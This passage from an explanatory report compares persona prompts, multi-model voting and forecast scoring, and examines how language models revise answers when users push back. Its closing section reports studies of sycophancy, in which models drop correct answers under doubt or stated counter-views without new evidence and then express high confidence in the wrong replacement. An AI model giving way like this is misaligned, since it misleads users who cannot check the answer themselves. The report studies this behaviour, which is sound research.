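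The table applies the formula to measured correlations. The first three effective numbers were calculated for this report from published correlations, and the tasks differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Voters | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 personas of GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 13 everyday personas, such as a taxi driver | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| 18 specialist personas, such as a literary critic | 0.39 | 2.4 |
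| 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The first row comes from *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), in which a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert judged whether a text supported a claim. The advocate and the expert were nearly redundant, with a correlation of 0.86. The sceptic was more independent, especially on the two sets of claims where its correlation with the advocate was below 0.4. The three read one another's arguments, which may have made their errors more alike.

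The last two rows compare different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the key. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, those unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time, but they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. That is still well above the panel's overall accuracy of 72 per cent, so agreement is some evidence that an answer is correct, though much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges.

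Even the strongest models are only a partial check on one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested the three models in the bottom row on pairs of answers where people had already marked the better one. Each model was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Hossain and colleagues also note that the formula measures how much information the group loses through shared errors, but doesn't predict how accurate its majority vote will be.

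*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. For one more machine opinion, a model from a different family is therefore a better first choice than a new persona.

### Considerations that the default misses

A good objection is that people consult several specialists to hear new points as well as to count votes. A cardiologist and a pharmacist may each raise a point that the other would miss, and that point can be valuable even if the two usually make the same mistakes.

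Personas seem to widen the range of points models make. In *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of simulated opinions, seven models gave fewer opinions per question with personas than without (204 against 338 in one comparison), but those opinions covered more categories. Adding detail to each persona increased variety less than adding different personas. The study did not measure whether the opinions were true, and a new opinion can still be wrong.

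In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) tested the idea on medical cases with known answers. Each of 570 short case descriptions had between two and seven correct diagnoses. For each case, a model invented five suitable specialists, who proposed diagnoses, challenged one another and voted on a final list. The panel's list contained 4 to 12 percentage points more of the correct diagnoses than a single answer from the same model, except with the smallest model, which did worse with a panel.

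The gains came mainly from hard cases. On average, the single answer contained no correct diagnosis in 89 cases, and the panel found at least one in 48 of them. Some of that improvement is luck, because a second single answer would also have found a correct diagnosis in a few of the 89. In the easiest quarter of cases, the share of listed diagnoses that were correct was 8.3 percentage points lower with the panel, so the specialists were adding wrong suggestions to lists that were already good.

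Coburn and colleagues also drew 35 single answers per case and combined them by majority vote, which found fewer correct diagnoses than the panel did. This control is useful but not quite fair, because a majority vote drops a diagnosis that only one run proposes, while the panel discussed all the specialists' suggestions before ranking them.

The benefit may not require a persona. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared running twelve prompts, each with a different strategy for checking a proof, with running the best single prompt twelve times. The varied prompts gave more accurate and more consistent verdicts. Merging all twelve into one long prompt worked about as well as the basic prompt. Instructions such as "look for a hidden assumption" and "test the smallest case" make the model search for errors in different ways without assigning it a persona.

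So a persona can be a reasonable source of suggestions. The surveyor's claim about the damp-proof course was false, but it was useful because it prompted the owner to go outside and look.

### Combining persona and default answers

A system that gathers several answers still has to settle on one, and without a key it must vote or let a model choose.

Kim and colleagues also compared voting with their own method, in which a model chooses between its persona answer and its default answer. On problems about people swapping objects, GPT-4 scored 46.0 per cent when voting among several default answers, 59.2 when voting among several persona answers, and 61.7 when choosing between one of each. GPT-3.5 scored 34.0, 33.7 and 42.2. Choosing took no more model calls than the persona vote, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

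However, the choosing prompt may explain part of this result. It instructed the model to solve the problem itself, step by step, before comparing the two answers, and the voters didn't get this extra attempt. A fairer test of the persona would have the same model choose between two default answers.

As on the algebra problems, choosing without the answer key was less accurate than choosing with it. On coin flips, GPT-4's choices achieved only about a third of the possible gain in accuracy over the persona alone.

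*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain from voting among many personas. The study asked 31 personas, including a postcolonial critic and a pirate, which of two stories was more like a third. On Qwen3 14B, a single persona was right 69 per cent of the time and the vote of all 31 was right 74 per cent. The specialist personas were slightly less accurate individually than the everyday ones, but their vote was as good or slightly better because their errors overlapped less. The main comparison is between the vote and single personas, so it doesn't show whether voting across 31 runs of a neutral prompt would have gained as much.

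On 99 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 31 personas was right. This is unsurprising with two options per question, and it gave little help in finding a better team. Upravitelev and colleagues searched for the best eight personas on 200 practice questions, where the chosen eight scored 82.0 per cent. On the 400 test questions, those eight scored 70.5 per cent, and a simple vote of all 31 scored 70.25 per cent.

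Rewriting the personas has limits too. Ji used a model to revise the prompts for the sceptic, the advocate and the domain expert, and tested the original set and seven revised versions on 120 new questions. The best version gained 5.8 points, all from cases where the original panel had abstained. Every version was wrong on 49 of the questions.

### Scoring a forecast after the event

Forecasts are the easiest of these questions to judge, provided that someone writes down the persona's probability and the default's before the outcome is known. The standard measure is the Brier score. For N forecasts it is

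(1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

Suppose a certain kind of event happens 70 per cent of the time. A forecaster who always says 70 per cent has an average score of

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

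A bolder forecaster who always says 90 per cent averages

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

The bold forecaster always favours the more likely outcome but scores no better than someone who always says 50 per cent. In general, if events happen with probability q, a forecast of p has an average squared error of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for being too bold or too timid.

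One outcome isn't enough to show which forecaster is better. Whenever the event happens, the bold forecast scores 0.01 and the careful one 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the worse forecaster has a 70 per cent chance of looking better on any single question. An evaluator would need about 165 independent questions to detect the difference with 80 per cent power.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on four models using the Brier score. The 100 questions were about events such as elections and price movements, and all of them resolved after the models' training data ended. One prompt gave the model the persona of a superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predicting events.

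The persona moved the forecasts further from 50 per cent, to an average distance of 17.1 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for the plain request. But the Brier score improved by only 0.001, which chance could easily explain. A true change of about 0.01 in either direction would also fit the results, so the test rules out a large benefit but not a small one. In a second study, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, a longer superforecaster persona improved the score by 0.002, which chance could also explain.

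| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 13.4 points | 0 |
| Superforecaster persona | 17.1 | −0.001 |
| Start from how often similar events happen | 15.9 | −0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 | +0.030 |

Asking for Bayesian reasoning produced the boldest forecasts of any prompt and made them clearly less accurate. In the second study, a prompt written by real superforecasters that called for odds under several conditions also reduced accuracy, worsening the score by 0.023. Prompts about how often similar events happen did slightly better than the plain request, but the gain was significant only in the simpler of two planned analyses. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. Even so, the persona result clearly shows that a prompt can change an answer in ways a reader would notice without making it more accurate.

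This method also works for some advice and research questions. "The bird is declining because of pesticides" can't be scored directly, but it implies that the bird's numbers should recover where farmers stop spraying. The user can ask how likely that recovery is and by what date. A user can't test a persona's answer if it implies no such observation.

### "Are you sure?"

Many users test an answer by asking the model to think again. Like a persona instruction, this request adds no facts about the question. It can correct a wrong answer or introduce an error, and the user can't tell which happened just from seeing the answer change.

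*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) counted both kinds of change in 29 open models that revised their own answers. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 comparisons on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. The table shows four of the results.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Right answers turned wrong | Wrong answers turned right | Change in accuracy |
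|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mathematics | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, reading | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one spoiled a much smaller share of its right ones. Yet the larger model lost accuracy, because it had so many more right answers to spoil. If A is the accuracy before revision, the change is

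(1 − A) × share of wrong answers corrected − A × share of right answers spoiled

For the larger Llama model's rates, revision pays only when accuracy starts below 87 per cent. (The smaller model's first score is oddly low for school mathematics, so some of its gain may come from a second chance to give a readable answer.)

The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang tested five versions on 11 models with the reading questions. Average accuracy fell with all five, but it fell least with a neutral request and more with forceful ones.

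Requests that express doubt can do more damage. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model with several kinds of pushback, including a bare "Are you sure?" The models abandoned 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of their right answers and corrected 12.5 and 14.0 per cent of their wrong ones. At those rates, pushback would raise accuracy only if about three-quarters or more of a model's initial answers were wrong.

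Results from 2025 were more favourable. In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), models under repeated pushback changed up to half of their initially wrong answers by the fourth turn and about a tenth of their right ones, although the replacement for a wrong answer can also be wrong. *PARROT* (2025) describes an earlier test, SycEval, in which models changed their answers under pushback in about 58 per cent of cases, more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The models, questions and wording differed, so these figures don't show a trend.

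Whether a model gives way under pressure seems to depend more on whether it can work out the answer itself than on whether it has already given it. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested seven models and found that they gave way on 3.5 per cent of the problems they could reliably solve and 35.5 per cent of those they couldn't. In conversations about one set of puzzles where the model had first answered correctly, it gave way 3 per cent of the time if it usually solved that puzzle and 39 per cent of the time if it usually failed.

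In *Who Flips?* (2026), the share of answers that changed under a counterargument differed by more than 60 points between exam subjects. It was lowest in formal scientific and mathematical subjects. This is a problem for questions without an answer key, because the share was higher in the humanities, social sciences and health, where users are less likely to be able to check the answer themselves.

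Huang and Zhang measured how often eleven leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, changed their answers under pushback, and subtracted the changes that occurred when they asked again without pushback. The effect of stating that the opposite answer was right was almost unrelated to the effect of questioning the model's answer. GPT-5 mini changed its moral judgements 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more often under mild doubt (22 points) than when the user stated the opposite view (13 points). Claude Opus 5 barely changed in either case. A model that keeps its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may therefore still change it when the user states the opposite view.

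Models also changed their answers about 40 points more often on questions where their answers were already split. If repeated runs disagree, a change after pushback mostly reflects the same uncertainty. On arithmetic, which has right answers, one model reworked the sum and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work. A user who can see the working can tell a correction from an unsupported change.

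Here too, a model's confidence is not a reliable sign that its answer is correct. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that had been led to abandon a correct answer gave their new, wrong one an average probability of 0.92.

A model should change its answer when the user supplies relevant evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore counts right answers lost to pushback that contains no new information separately from wrong answers corrected after the user supplies evidence. Telling the model what an outside check found is a better follow-up than asking "Are you sure?" For example, telling the surveyor persona "There is a line of slate in the mortar" gives it a reason to reconsider its answer about the damp-proof course, and the owner can judge whether the new answer takes the slate into account.
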